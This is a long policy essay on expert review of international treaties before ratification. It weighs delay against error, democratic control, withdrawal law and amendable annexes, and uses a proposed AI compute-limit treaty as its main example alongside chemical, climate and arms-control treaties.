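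Other measures show steadier growth. The research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a capabilities index, which has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise 28 points in two years, more than the gap of about 24 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. Even on this measure, a new generation of models would be out by the time reviewers published a two-year study.

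But negotiation usually takes longer than review. The Council of Europe took two years to agree on its AI convention, which is enough time for six doublings at a rate of one every four months. A four-month review that began only after the talks would have added enough time for a seventh.

### Acting first or reviewing first

A limit on training can prevent a dangerous model only if it takes effect before someone trains that model. If the danger is close, a flawed treaty that takes effect in time may be more useful than a good one that is late. A fixed compute limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve, including while experts review the treaty.

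Opponents can also use review to stall. Eckes (2024), in *Judicial Control of the European Union and the Member States’ Trade*, describes court challenges by EU institutions and member states as "politics with legal means", pursued by those who lost the political argument. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that some governments and businesses in the Mercosur countries feared the referral was a delaying tactic, but that some members of the European Parliament supported it as a legal precaution and did not necessarily oppose the deal. The temptation to stall would be greater with an AI treaty. A company ahead in training large models could profit from every month before a limit applied, and it would look responsible if it asked for another study.

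Supporters of reviewing first can reply that when a subject moves fast, a hurried text is more likely to be wrong, and that governments are slow to correct mistakes. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to fix their definition of intrusion software, longer than any review in the table above. But long reviews become outdated too. The Geneva experts' 1958 estimates of what seismic stations could identify were accepted only until the next American tests, a few months later.

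How much a review must improve a treaty to justify the delay depends largely on how long the treaty will stay useful. Suppose an unreviewed treaty has a probability p of working and would be useful for T years. A review that delays it by d years leaves T − d years of use. If the danger is the same every year, the review breaks even when it raises the probability of success by

p × d / (T − d)

As an invented example, suppose p, the chance of success without review, is 60% and T, the time the treaty would stay useful, is ten years. A four-month delay is then worthwhile if the review raises the chance of success by at least about 2 percentage points, and a two-year delay if it raises it by at least 15. If AI progress makes the treaty useless after three years, the four-month delay requires a gain of 7.5 points. The two-year delay can't be worthwhile in that case, because even certain success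 would not make up for losing two of the three years.

The level of danger cancels out of this formula, so believing that AI is extremely dangerous is not in itself a reason to skip review. The timing of the danger does affect the result: the case for acting before review is stronger than these figures suggest if the danger is highest in the next few months, and weaker if the danger rises later. For most plausible values, a delay of a few months is easy to justify, but a delay of two years is not.

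### Ways to limit the delay

A fixed deadline is the simplest protection against stalling. The EU court has none, although it can expedite a case. Opponents would still gain from a slow review unless there were also a rule for missed deadlines, such as requiring reviewers to publish what they have and then letting the government proceed. A government that disliked scrutiny could exploit that rule by withholding evidence until time ran out, so the review period should start only when reviewers have the full text and the data behind it.

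Reviewers with a short deadline also need a narrow question. Schubert's commission had to cover an entire trade agreement in about two months. In the same time, a few specialists could check whether an AI treaty's limits on chips and compute are consistent with each other, but they could not work out from scratch how quickly training methods improve.

Much of that slower work can take place during the talks because it does not depend on the final wording. Experts can estimate efficiency gains, detection limits and false alarms before negotiators choose any numbers, much as the Group of Scientific Experts tested its seismic network before the test ban talks began. Courts can also examine drafts. The Commission asked the EU court in November 2025 for an opinion on a draft agreement for the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the legal article *Between lights and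 shadows*. The court had rejected an earlier draft in 2014.

The earlier review starts, the less it delays ratification. If Parliament had referred the Mercosur agreement in November 2025, the Court would have had it about two months sooner, a small saving in a procedure that typically takes one to two years. Starting at the mandate stage would save far more time, but negotiators would have to share drafts they prefer to keep secret, and could still change the text on the last night of talks. A second, shorter review would have to cover those changes. Different experts should probably do the second review, since those who have advised on a text for two years may find it hard to criticize.

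Governments can also apply an agreement provisionally, with a clause that ends it after, say, twelve months unless the reviewers have reported and parliament has approved it. Ministers who wanted the agreement would then have a reason to help the review finish on time. The Mercosur trade terms, by contrast, continue until someone ends them. White & Case notes that provisional application could end if the EU does not complete ratification, but probably without affecting goods already imported.

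The clause would have to stop governments from finalizing the agreement before the review ends. Cremona describes two cases in which the EU concluded an agreement while the Court was still considering it. The first agreement was about bananas, and the Court dismissed Germany's request for an opinion as "devoid of purpose". The second was about sending passenger data to the United States. The European Parliament withdrew its request for an opinion and later won a separate case against the decision to conclude the agreement.

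For AI, a lapse clause would suit some commitments much better than others. The United States and China could try an incident channel for a year and close it with little harm. But if a limit on training expired on a known date, developers could prepare large runs in advance and start them the next day. Opponents of the limit would also have a new reason to make the review fail. Governments could instead keep the limit in force after an adverse report and give themselves 90 days to renegotiate the faulty clause. Developers would have no gap to exploit, but states would have to keep obeying a rule that their own experts had rejected.

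## Does expert review strengthen or weaken democratic control?

A longer review gives experts more influence over whether a country joins a treaty, and voters cannot remove an expert they disagree with. But without independent advice, members of parliament have to rely on the officials who negotiated the text, who are also unelected. Much depends on whether parliament can reject the experts' findings. Advice helps members decide, but a power for experts to block a treaty would take the decision away from them.

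### Why parliaments need their own advice

Governments have good reasons to negotiate in private. If a minister told parliament the weakest terms she would accept, the other governments would soon know them too. But privacy also means that members of parliament usually see the agreement's terms only when nobody wants to reopen them.

The minister presenting the gas treaty might say that its sensors will catch cheats. Few members would work out from the detection rates in the annex that a cheat could go undetected for years, or that most accusations could be false. The officials who could explain this want the treaty to pass. An independent reviewer would tell members about both possibilities, and members could still decide that the treaty was worth having.

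Legislators need more than access to the text to exercise democratic control over an agreement. In 2016 the German government let members of parliament read drafts of a planned EU–US trade agreement in a supervised room in Berlin. They could take handwritten notes but could not copy the text or bring their staff. A member who did not already understand trade law would have learned little. India's Left parties had even less access in 2008.

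Elected members can also observe the talks directly. In 1985 the US Senate set up an Arms Control Observer Group, whose members travelled to Geneva to follow negotiations with the Soviet Union. Observers can learn what negotiators gave up and why, and can warn them early about terms the Senate would reject. But observers still need experts to answer technical questions, such as whether a neutron detector works.

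### How experts gain influence

Critics of expert review worry more about who chooses the questions than about the calculations. If a government asks reviewers of the gas treaty only about health, they will count asthma cases and ignore the town that loses its factory. A member of parliament who hears that the review was favourable may not notice the omission. Kohler (2022), in *Science-Policy Interfaces*, distinguishes between scientific bodies that take their agendas from the parties to a treaty and stand-alone bodies with their own governing boards. Parliaments do not choose the questions in either case.

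Faith in experts is older than most modern democracies. According to Changing Global Orders' *Beyond ‘Following the Experts’*, the founders of the first international organizations in the nineteenth century saw science as a universal language, although those who spoke for it were mostly white European men.

The best-known account of how experts influence governments comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, in his 1992 introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for testing claims, and a policy aim. Politicians facing an unfamiliar problem turn to such a network, and its members gain lasting influence if they obtain government posts. In earlier research on Mediterranean pollution, Haas had found that countries supported stronger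 controls where marine scientists and ecologists had gained influence in the administration.

Haas regarded these networks mainly as a help to international cooperation, but his definition supports part of the critics' case. If experts share values and a policy aim as well as knowledge, their advice is not purely technical. Critics of his theory have pointed out that governments may pick experts who already agree with them. Ministers would then still be in charge but could present their preference as science.

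Orangias studied the formal role of scientific bodies in two environmental treaties and found that they supplied evidence, gave advice and met negotiators directly. The most productive meetings were part of a "structured expert dialogue" on the Paris temperature goal. From 2013 to 2015, governments put about 330 questions to scientists, who answered them in four sessions and about 60 presentations. The final report advised governments to treat 2°C as a "defence line" and to push that line as low as possible, though it acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was weaker.

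Deciding how far to push the line means deciding how much to pay for safety, so this advice went beyond science. But the scientists did not impose it. A group drawn from two of the climate convention's bodies, both open to all member governments, ran the sessions and wrote the report, and the governments then decided what to put in the treaty.

Much of the other contact between scientists and negotiators took place inside national delegations, where outsiders could not follow it. Orangias also found no conflict-of-interest policy at either scientific body that worked on the high-seas treaty. Orangias did not measure how much the advice changed either text or what parliaments knew about it, and Haas was not mainly concerned with parliaments. Their research shows how experts gain access to governments, but not whether legislators lose control as a result.

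### The Rotterdam Convention's committee

The Rotterdam Convention, a 1998 agreement on trade in hazardous chemicals, is a useful test because its experts only advise and governments have often rejected their advice. Once a chemical is on the convention's main list, Annex III, each country decides whether to accept imports; the listing itself does not ban the chemical. Exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect each country's decision.

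A Chemical Review Committee of 31 experts recommends which chemicals to list. It acts when countries in at least two regions have notified the convention that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. The committee checks whether the notifications meet the treaty's criteria and does not have to do its own risk assessment. The parties then decide by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a listing.

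The committee is not fully independent, because governments nominate its members and the parties elect them. At the latest conference, in May 2025, two parties blocked the nominations from central and eastern Europe, and the conference elected nobody from the region, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

The committee recommended listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, in February 2005, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos*. Builders in many countries still use it in roofing and pipes, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies every form of asbestos as a cause of cancer. In 2006 the parties agreed that chrysotile met the criteria, but they failed to agree on listing it then or at any of the next nine meetings.

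Reports of five of these meetings name the objectors. Insurance Journal (2011) lists them for 2011, The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* lists them for 2013, NTUC Phl's *Asbestos blocked for 6th time from hazardous substances list* lists them for 2017, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 9 May 2023* (2023) lists them for 2023.

| Meeting | Reported objectors |
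|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam |
| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2017 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |
| 2025 | Six parties |

Canada, Ukraine, Iran and Peru changed sides and supported listing in 2023. Canada had by then closed its asbestos mines and banned the mineral. Russia, the world's largest producer, and Kazakhstan, another large producer, continued to object. This suggests that economic interests mattered more than doubts about the evidence.

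In public, however, the objectors argued on scientific grounds, saying in 2023 that there was too little recent research showing harm to workers. The Council of the European Union (2023) noted that they wanted an assessment of new data, which the treaty's criteria did not provide for. In this case governments seem to have presented a political choice as a technical one, which is what critics fear experts will do.

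Other parties tried to get around the veto in 2023. Switzerland, Australia and Mali had proposed a new annex, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*, though Mali later withdrew its sponsorship. A brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023) explains that if the full conference failed to agree on listing a chemical, countries that had joined the annex could have listed it by a three-quarters vote. The listing would have bound only those countries.

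The amendment needed three-quarters of the votes. *Rotterdam Convention reform campaign gets close in Geneva* (2023), by APHEDA, an Australian trade union group that campaigned for the change, reports that 92 countries, or 70%, voted for it. On those figures, about seven countries would have had to switch sides for it to pass. Russia twice challenged the decision to hold a vote, and delegates settled each challenge by secret ballot, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*. Voters at home therefore could not find out how their governments had voted on those challenges.

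In May 2025, six parties again opposed listing chrysotile. Kazakhstan proposed that the conference drop any item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings, but withdrew the proposal. The rule would have let objectors block an item by waiting. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for the next conference, expected in Panama City in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### Democratic control or obstruction?

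The objectors can fairly say that the committee only checks notifications against criteria, and that someone also has to consider jobs, prices and food supplies. Governments are better placed to do that than chemists, and some of the objecting governments, such as India's, answer to voters.

This argument is strongest for pesticides. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct treats any pesticide in Annex III as highly hazardous, and Argentina says that private certification bodies then shut its farmers out of markets. Brazil complained in 2025 that the committee relied on national bans that "clearly lack in quality". However, the draft report of the meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025) records that, in the debates on two of the pesticides, a delegate speaking for a group of countries cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected prices or trade. Objectors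 can also change their minds. In 2025 the parties listed two pesticides, carbosulfan and a form of fenthion, after about ten years of refusals.

The argument is much weaker for chrysotile. It is an industrial mineral, so the code on pesticides does not apply to it. A country that wants to keep using chrysotile could also accept a listing and go on consenting to imports.

The veto also affects countries that want the listing. An importing country can ban chrysotile under its own law, but without a listing the convention does not require the exporting country to stop its companies from sending it. At the 2006 meeting, Nigeria's delegate said the African delegates had agreed to support listing, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group. Russia's objection therefore reduced what those governments could do for their own citizens, which makes the chrysotile refusals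 look more like obstruction than democratic control.

The consensus rule is at fault, since the experts could not overrule anyone. The Stockholm Convention, which covers pollutants that persist in the environment, lets parties vote when consensus fails and allows each country to opt out of a new listing. In 2025 its parties agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos. Days later, the parties to the Rotterdam Convention could not agree even to share information about it when it was traded.

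A parliament that ignores expert advice and rejects a treaty normally keeps only its own country out, so it has a much stronger claim to be exercising democratic control than a government that stops other countries from acting. This difference disappears when a treaty cannot take effect until particular countries ratify it, as with the nuclear test ban. The unofficial draft treaty on AI would give the United States and China a veto over new technical limits, so an expert recommendation to lower the compute limit could stall for years, as the recommendation on chrysotile has.

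### What is harder about AI

The companies that an AI treaty would regulate hold much of the knowledge its reviewers would need. The Stockholm Convention's experts faced this problem with UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. The airline industry, apparently mistaken about its own supply chain, assured them that it was already replacing UV-328 in certain tapes and adhesives. After the parties agreed in 2023 to eliminate the chemical, it turned up in those products on nearly 4,000 aircraft, and in 2025 the parties had to reopen the listing to add an exemption.

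An AI company could likewise be wrong about what its models can do, or have reasons to mislead reviewers. It could sometimes benefit from stricter rules. For example, a company with unusually efficient training methods might welcome a strict compute limit that hurt its rivals more.

Reviewers would lose company engineers' knowledge if they left them out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has long included industry specialists on its technical panels because they knew which substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals worked. A review of an AI agreement could take evidence from company staff but not let them write the conclusions. The review's own specialists would then need to test the most important claims in that evidence.

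Secrecy limits how much expert review can strengthen democratic control. If a panel studies secret intelligence and publishes only its conclusions, members of parliament have to trust the panel instead of the negotiators. That is an improvement if the panel is independent, but members still can't check its reasoning. A few members from more than one party could get security clearances, read the full report and confirm that the published conclusions match it. Commercial secrets should be easier to handle, because reviewers can often publish their findings without revealing the code they examined.

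Experts also disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Suppose five members of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe without a treaty at 1% and the other five put it at 20%. A member of parliament who thinks the treaty is worthwhile only if it removes a risk of at least 5% would vote for it on the second estimate and against it on the first. If the panel reported only the average of 10.5%, which none of the experts believes, the choice would look clearer than it is.

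Whoever chooses the panel could determine its verdict. AI experts do not form a single epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they share neither a view of the danger nor a policy aim. A government could appoint specialists who expect disaster if it wants a treaty, or specialists who do not if it opposes one.

### Safeguards and where governments have tried them

Governments have tried most of the obvious safeguards, though mainly in other kinds of review.

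| Safeguard | Where it has been tried | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Rotterdam Convention's committee | Governments can ignore them |
| Disclosed interests | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; Montreal Protocol panels | Disclosure does not remove the interest |
| Recorded dissent | US National Academies; Montreal Protocol panels | A weak minority view can look as strong as the majority's |
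| Two competing panels | A CIA exercise in 1976 | Each panel may argue a case |
| A duty to answer the advice | Dutch treaty bills; British climate law | The government answers, not parliament |

The committee published its reasons for recommending that chrysotile asbestos be listed. Those reasons did not persuade the countries that export asbestos, but anyone can read them and see that the objections have little to do with the treaty's criteria.

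Rules on conflicts of interest are uneven. The UN's general ethics rules cover its staff but not the unpaid outside experts who do much of this work. The climate panel has a full policy, and annual compliance reports almost always recorded full compliance, but the panel disclosed no conflicts in the reports that Orangias examined. Readers could not tell whether the reports' authors had no outside interests or had interests that the panel judged harmless. Orangias proposes one policy for all scientific experts who work with the UN. For an AI treaty, reviewers should list their shares, research funding, recent employers and any public campaigning for or against a treaty in the report itself.

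Recorded dissent would suit reviews of AI agreements because an average of expert opinions can hide a split among the experts. The US National Academies let a panel member who disagrees publish a short dissent with the report, and the Montreal Protocol's panels must include minority views. Dissenters should have to say which fact or assumption they reject, so that members of parliament can tell a dispute about evidence from one about how much risk to accept.

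Competing expert panels are riskier. In 1976 the CIA let a team of outsiders examine the same secret evidence on Soviet forces as its own analysts. Officials had chosen people who already saw Soviet intentions as threatening. The team concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat, but several of the team's own estimates later proved far too high. A Senate committee criticized the team for representing only one point of view. If a parliament wanted two panels on an AI treaty, the government and the opposition could each nominate one. The panels could then jointly list the facts they agreed on and explain why they disagreed about the rest.

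Requiring a government to answer expert advice gives experts some influence without letting them make the decision. The Dutch government must reply to the Council of State's advice on treaty bills. In Britain, an expert committee recommends limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and a government that sets a different limit must publish its reasons. Both duties fall on ministers, and none of the treaty procedures described so far requires parliament itself to answer independent experts before it votes.

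A simple rule could require a parliamentary committee to publish a reply to each of the reviewers' main findings before the vote could take place. Each reply could be a single sentence, for example that the committee accepts that monitoring sensors will miss some cheating and recommends ratifying anyway. Under this rule, opponents of the nuclear test ban in the US Senate in 1999 would have had to say in writing whether they rejected the laboratory directors' assessment of the weapons or accepted it and opposed the treaty for other reasons.

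## How hard is a treaty to undo once it binds?

Expert warnings matter most before a vote that parliament cannot easily reverse. Most treaties let a state leave after giving notice, and states do leave them. But withdrawal ends only the legal duties. The state would still have to rebuild any equipment it dismantled under the treaty, and it could not take back what inspectors had learned.

### The law of leaving

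Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Most treaties have a withdrawal clause that sets the procedure and notice period for leaving. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, found that some of these clauses allow exit at any time, some only after a fixed number of years, and some only at set intervals.

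Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give reasons, but those in arms-control treaties usually do. A typical one lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The state makes this judgment itself, so it must explain its decision but does not have to prove that it is right.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless it shows that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, describes how the convention's drafters disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, listed trade treaties among those that do and disarmament treaties among those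 that continue indefinitely, but the final text includes neither list.

In 1997, North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights covenant that has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal would require the consent of every other party, and North Korea is still a party today. An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause could lead to the same dispute.

Article 62 offers a narrow way out if circumstances change fundamentally. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Hungary relied on this rule when it abandoned a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It argued, among other things, that scientists had since learned more about the environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected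 the argument in 1997, holding that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty's own articles allowed the two countries to take them into account. A state that discovered a technical mistake in an AI treaty after joining would probably also fail if it relied on Article 62.

Even a lawful exit leaves some duties in place. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal does not affect rights and obligations that arose while the treaty applied. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that many investment treaties keep protecting existing investors for ten to twenty years after withdrawal.

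A state can revoke its notice of withdrawal from a treaty before the notice takes effect. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court, but a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017. In the United States, by contrast, the usual view is that the president can withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval.

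### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. From 1975 on, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. But only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945 had lost a member this way.

Many of these exits were routine, such as leaving an old labour convention when joining its replacement. The figures also omit exits from treaties between two states, including some of the best-known exits from arms control agreements. The figures show that leaving a treaty is a normal legal act, but not how easily a state could leave one on which its security depended.

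States also limit in advance how long their commitments last. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that the typical one has a finite duration. This was true of over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

A short notice period makes a treaty easier to leave. This encourages states to join, because they can withdraw if the agreement turns out badly, but it also makes them reluctant to spend money on complying, because their partners may leave too. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined notice periods in 86 agreements. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), this work supports the view that a long notice period makes sudden, opportunistic exits less likely. That would matter for an AI treaty, because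 a state could gain a lead by training a large model while its rivals held back.

Leaving also harms a state's diplomatic relations. Averell Schmidt, a political scientist, finds that the other members of a treaty ratify fewer agreements with a state after it withdraws. But threatening to leave can get a treaty's terms changed. The United States once gave notice that it would quit the Warsaw Convention, which limited what airlines owed to injured passengers, and revoked the notice after getting the changes it wanted. A small country would have much less chance of correcting a technical fault this way.

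### Two exits from arms control

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it cited extraordinary events. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Work on missile silos in Alaska began within days, and the first interceptor was in place about two years later.

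The withdrawal freed the United States to build defences, but the next day Russia abandoned START II, a separate agreement that was not yet in force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, gave six months' notice, and left on 2 August 2019.

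Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. It could do this so quickly because it used a version of the navy's Tomahawk, and the treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships. The army did not receive its first battery of new launchers until late 2022. The United States never rebuilt the Pershing II, the ballistic missile it had destroyed under the treaty.

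### What withdrawal does not bring back

In both cases the legal exit took six months, while practical recovery took years and was incomplete. The speed of recovery depends partly on what the treaty allowed the country to keep. A country that still has related factories and trained engineers can restart much sooner than one that has lost them.

Secrets revealed under a treaty are harder to take back than equipment. For 13 years under the 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched one in Utah, and neither country could take back what the other had learned.

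Treaties can also change whole industries. Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies closed plants that made ozone-destroying gases, and manufacturers redesigned their refrigerators. A country that left the protocol now would regain the right to make the old gases, but it would have few factories to make them in and few customers.

Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, owners could keep their chips in monitored facilities, so they could probably resume large training runs within months if the treaty ended. Other effects would be harder to undo, because inspectors who had read a company's training code would remember it, and researchers who had moved to other fields might not return. Rivals would also be free to resume training at the same time, so a state that left might face a more dangerous AI race than before.

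### Finke's plan for ending an AI agreement

Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will end or loosen one day, but few explain when. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, looks for guidance in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. The table gives the terms of some of these treaties.

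| Treaty | When a party may leave | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | From the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | After extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | After extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | After 4 years | 1 year | Nobody |
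| New START, 2010 | After extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody; it expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | After 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |

Finke found that none of the treaties sets conditions for ending it entirely. Some have an end date, but a date doesn't show whether the danger has passed. The treaties' exit rules mostly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

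That gap may matter little for a ban on biological weapons, because nobody expects to need those weapons again. It matters more for AI, because states would be giving up large benefits and would want to know under what conditions they could regain them.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement capping training compute. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

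A state could also leave earlier, after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. Finke based this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far was built in about four months, so members that gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time it was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined.

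The reasoning is clear, but it depends heavily on one construction record. If builders became faster, four months would be too long for the members in this scenario. The short notice could also help a member that wanted to defect, because that member could prepare quietly before giving notice and leave the others four months to react. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no capable state remained outside the agreement. However, governments unsure about the benefits of AI might then refuse to sign, and a treaty without the clause would raise all the uncertainties of Article 56.

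### A test for when review pays

A simple calculation can show when a prior review is worth the delay. Let p be the chance that the treaty has a serious fault, d the chance that review finds the fault in time for someone to correct it, and L the loss from being bound by a faulty treaty. Let c be the cost of each month's delay and T the number of months added. (The letters p, d and T had other meanings in the earlier formula about delay.)

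Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L from faults that the reviewers miss or nobody corrects, plus c × T from the delay. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c × T

T counts only the time that review adds, so when it is zero almost any useful review is worthwhile.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20%, d is 50%, L is 100 units and c is 1 unit a month. Review then saves 10 units on average, which justifies a delay of up to ten months. A four-month delay would lose 4 units, while a two-year delay would lose 24.

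Now suppose the state could leave easily and recover almost everything, so that L is only 20. Review then saves 2 units, which is no longer enough to justify a four-month delay.

A short notice period does not by itself make L small, though. Suppose a faulty treaty causes 2 units of harm a month, the government takes four months to discover the fault, and it must then give six months' notice. Over those ten months, the harm adds up to 20 units. If the treaty has also caused 80 units of permanent damage, L is 100, and abolishing the notice period would reduce it only to 88.

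The monthly loss from delay, c, can also grow while states wait. If c starts at 1 unit and grows by 20% each month, the total loss is 5.4 units after four months and about 390 after two years.

| Invented case | Saving from review | Cost of a 4-month delay | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse, steady danger | 10 | 4 | 10 months |
| Easy to reverse, steady danger | 2 | 4 | 2 months |
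| Hard to reverse, growing danger | 10 | 5.4 | 6 months |
| Easy to reverse, growing danger | 2 | 5.4 | Under 2 months |

The value of d depends on timing and the government as well as the reviewers' skill. Schubert's commission, which reported on the EU–Canada trade agreement after signature, had almost no chance of getting the text corrected. If d in the first case were 10% instead of 50%, review would save only 2 units, the same as if the treaty were easy to leave.

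### The option value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop a wild area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that when a choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, often called option value. In the test, p × d × L is the value of the information that review supplies before the state commits. In the first invented case, waiting four months yields information worth 10 units and loses 4 units through delay, for a net benefit of 6.

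The simplest version of this theory assumes that a person who waits can still make the same choice later, which is not always true of treaties. In 2000 the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversible loss. Money that society spends on cutting pollution is hard to recover, which favours waiting, but pollution may also do permanent damage, which favours acting now.

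Two people can therefore disagree about reviewing an AI treaty even though both worry about irreversibility. Suppose two members of parliament agree that p is 20% and d is 50%, and are considering a four-month review. One fears a permanent international authority that controls computing and that no state can leave. She sets L at 500 and c at 1, so the review prevents an expected loss of 50 units, while the delay adds 4. The other fears that somebody will train an uncontrollable AI system before the treaty takes effect. He sets L at 100 and c at 20, so the review prevents an expected loss of 10 units, while the delay adds 80. They could vote differently on whether to wait for an expert report on chips and monitoring even if both would accept its findings.

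The second member may be overlooking one kind of fault, however. A treaty can be too weak as well as too strict. Suppose its compute limit is so loose that it prevents nothing, and the parties would take M months to notice and correct it. Being bound by that treaty means M months without protection, while each month of review means one month without protection. L is then c × M, and the test becomes

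p × d × M > T

As in the earlier delay formula, the size of the danger cancels out, but its timing still matters. If M is 60 months, and p and d are as before, a review of up to six months is worthwhile even for someone who thinks disaster very likely. The two members should therefore ask which faults are likely and when the danger will be greatest. Experts can at least help to estimate both.

### Expiry dates

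If a treaty ends on a fixed date, nobody has to negotiate an exit, and a fault can bind the state only until then. Huysmans and Crombez describe limited duration as an alternative to exit clauses. A fixed end date also forces governments to reconsider the treaty, with evidence that no reviewer had at the start.

But an expiry date ends good terms along with bad ones. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term, and the two countries used the one five-year extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

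If an AI cap had a known expiry date, developers could time their training runs around it and, as Finke points out, companies and other interested groups would know exactly when to press governments not to renew it. Finke's plan also gives power to members that refuse to cooperate, because a member that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. He suggests that moving to the next phase could require only some members to agree, though the others might not accept that.

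An expiry date also doesn't reverse permanent damage. If the 80 units of lasting loss in the earlier example occurred in the first year, ending the treaty after five years would recover none of them. Expiry dates are a better substitute for review when a fault does a little harm every month than when it does most of its harm at once.

### Technical annexes that parties can amend

Negotiators can also put numbers and lists in an annex and let the parties change it without ratifying a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol uses a similar method for its timetables. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990, after more evidence of damage and advice from the protocol's expert panels, they decided to phase the gases out by 2000, and in 1992 industrialized countries moved their deadline to 1996. If consensus fails, a two-thirds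 majority can make such adjustments, which bind every party after six months. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment that states must ratify.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure for changing its lists of toxic chemicals, but the parties did not change them until November 2019, more than twenty years after the convention took effect. They then added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A quick procedure therefore helps only if somebody notices a problem and enough governments want to solve it.

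An AI treaty would need an amendable annex more than most treaties do. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a compute limit fixed for Finke's five years would end up allowing 243 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, or nearly 7,800 times as much if they become 6 times as efficient each year. No review before ratification could choose a limit that stayed suitable for that long. But an annex is of little use if one country can block every change, as either the United States or China could under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

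If an annex let the parties easily correct half of the likely faults, p in the first invented case would fall from 20% to 10%. Review would save 5 units instead of 10, so a four-month delay would still be just worthwhile. The remaining faults would be in the main text, such as a poor definition of restricted research or an unworkable voting rule. Members of parliament would lose some control, since officials could tighten or loosen a limit after the vote. Publishing a short expert report on each proposed change before the parties decided would at least show members what was changing.

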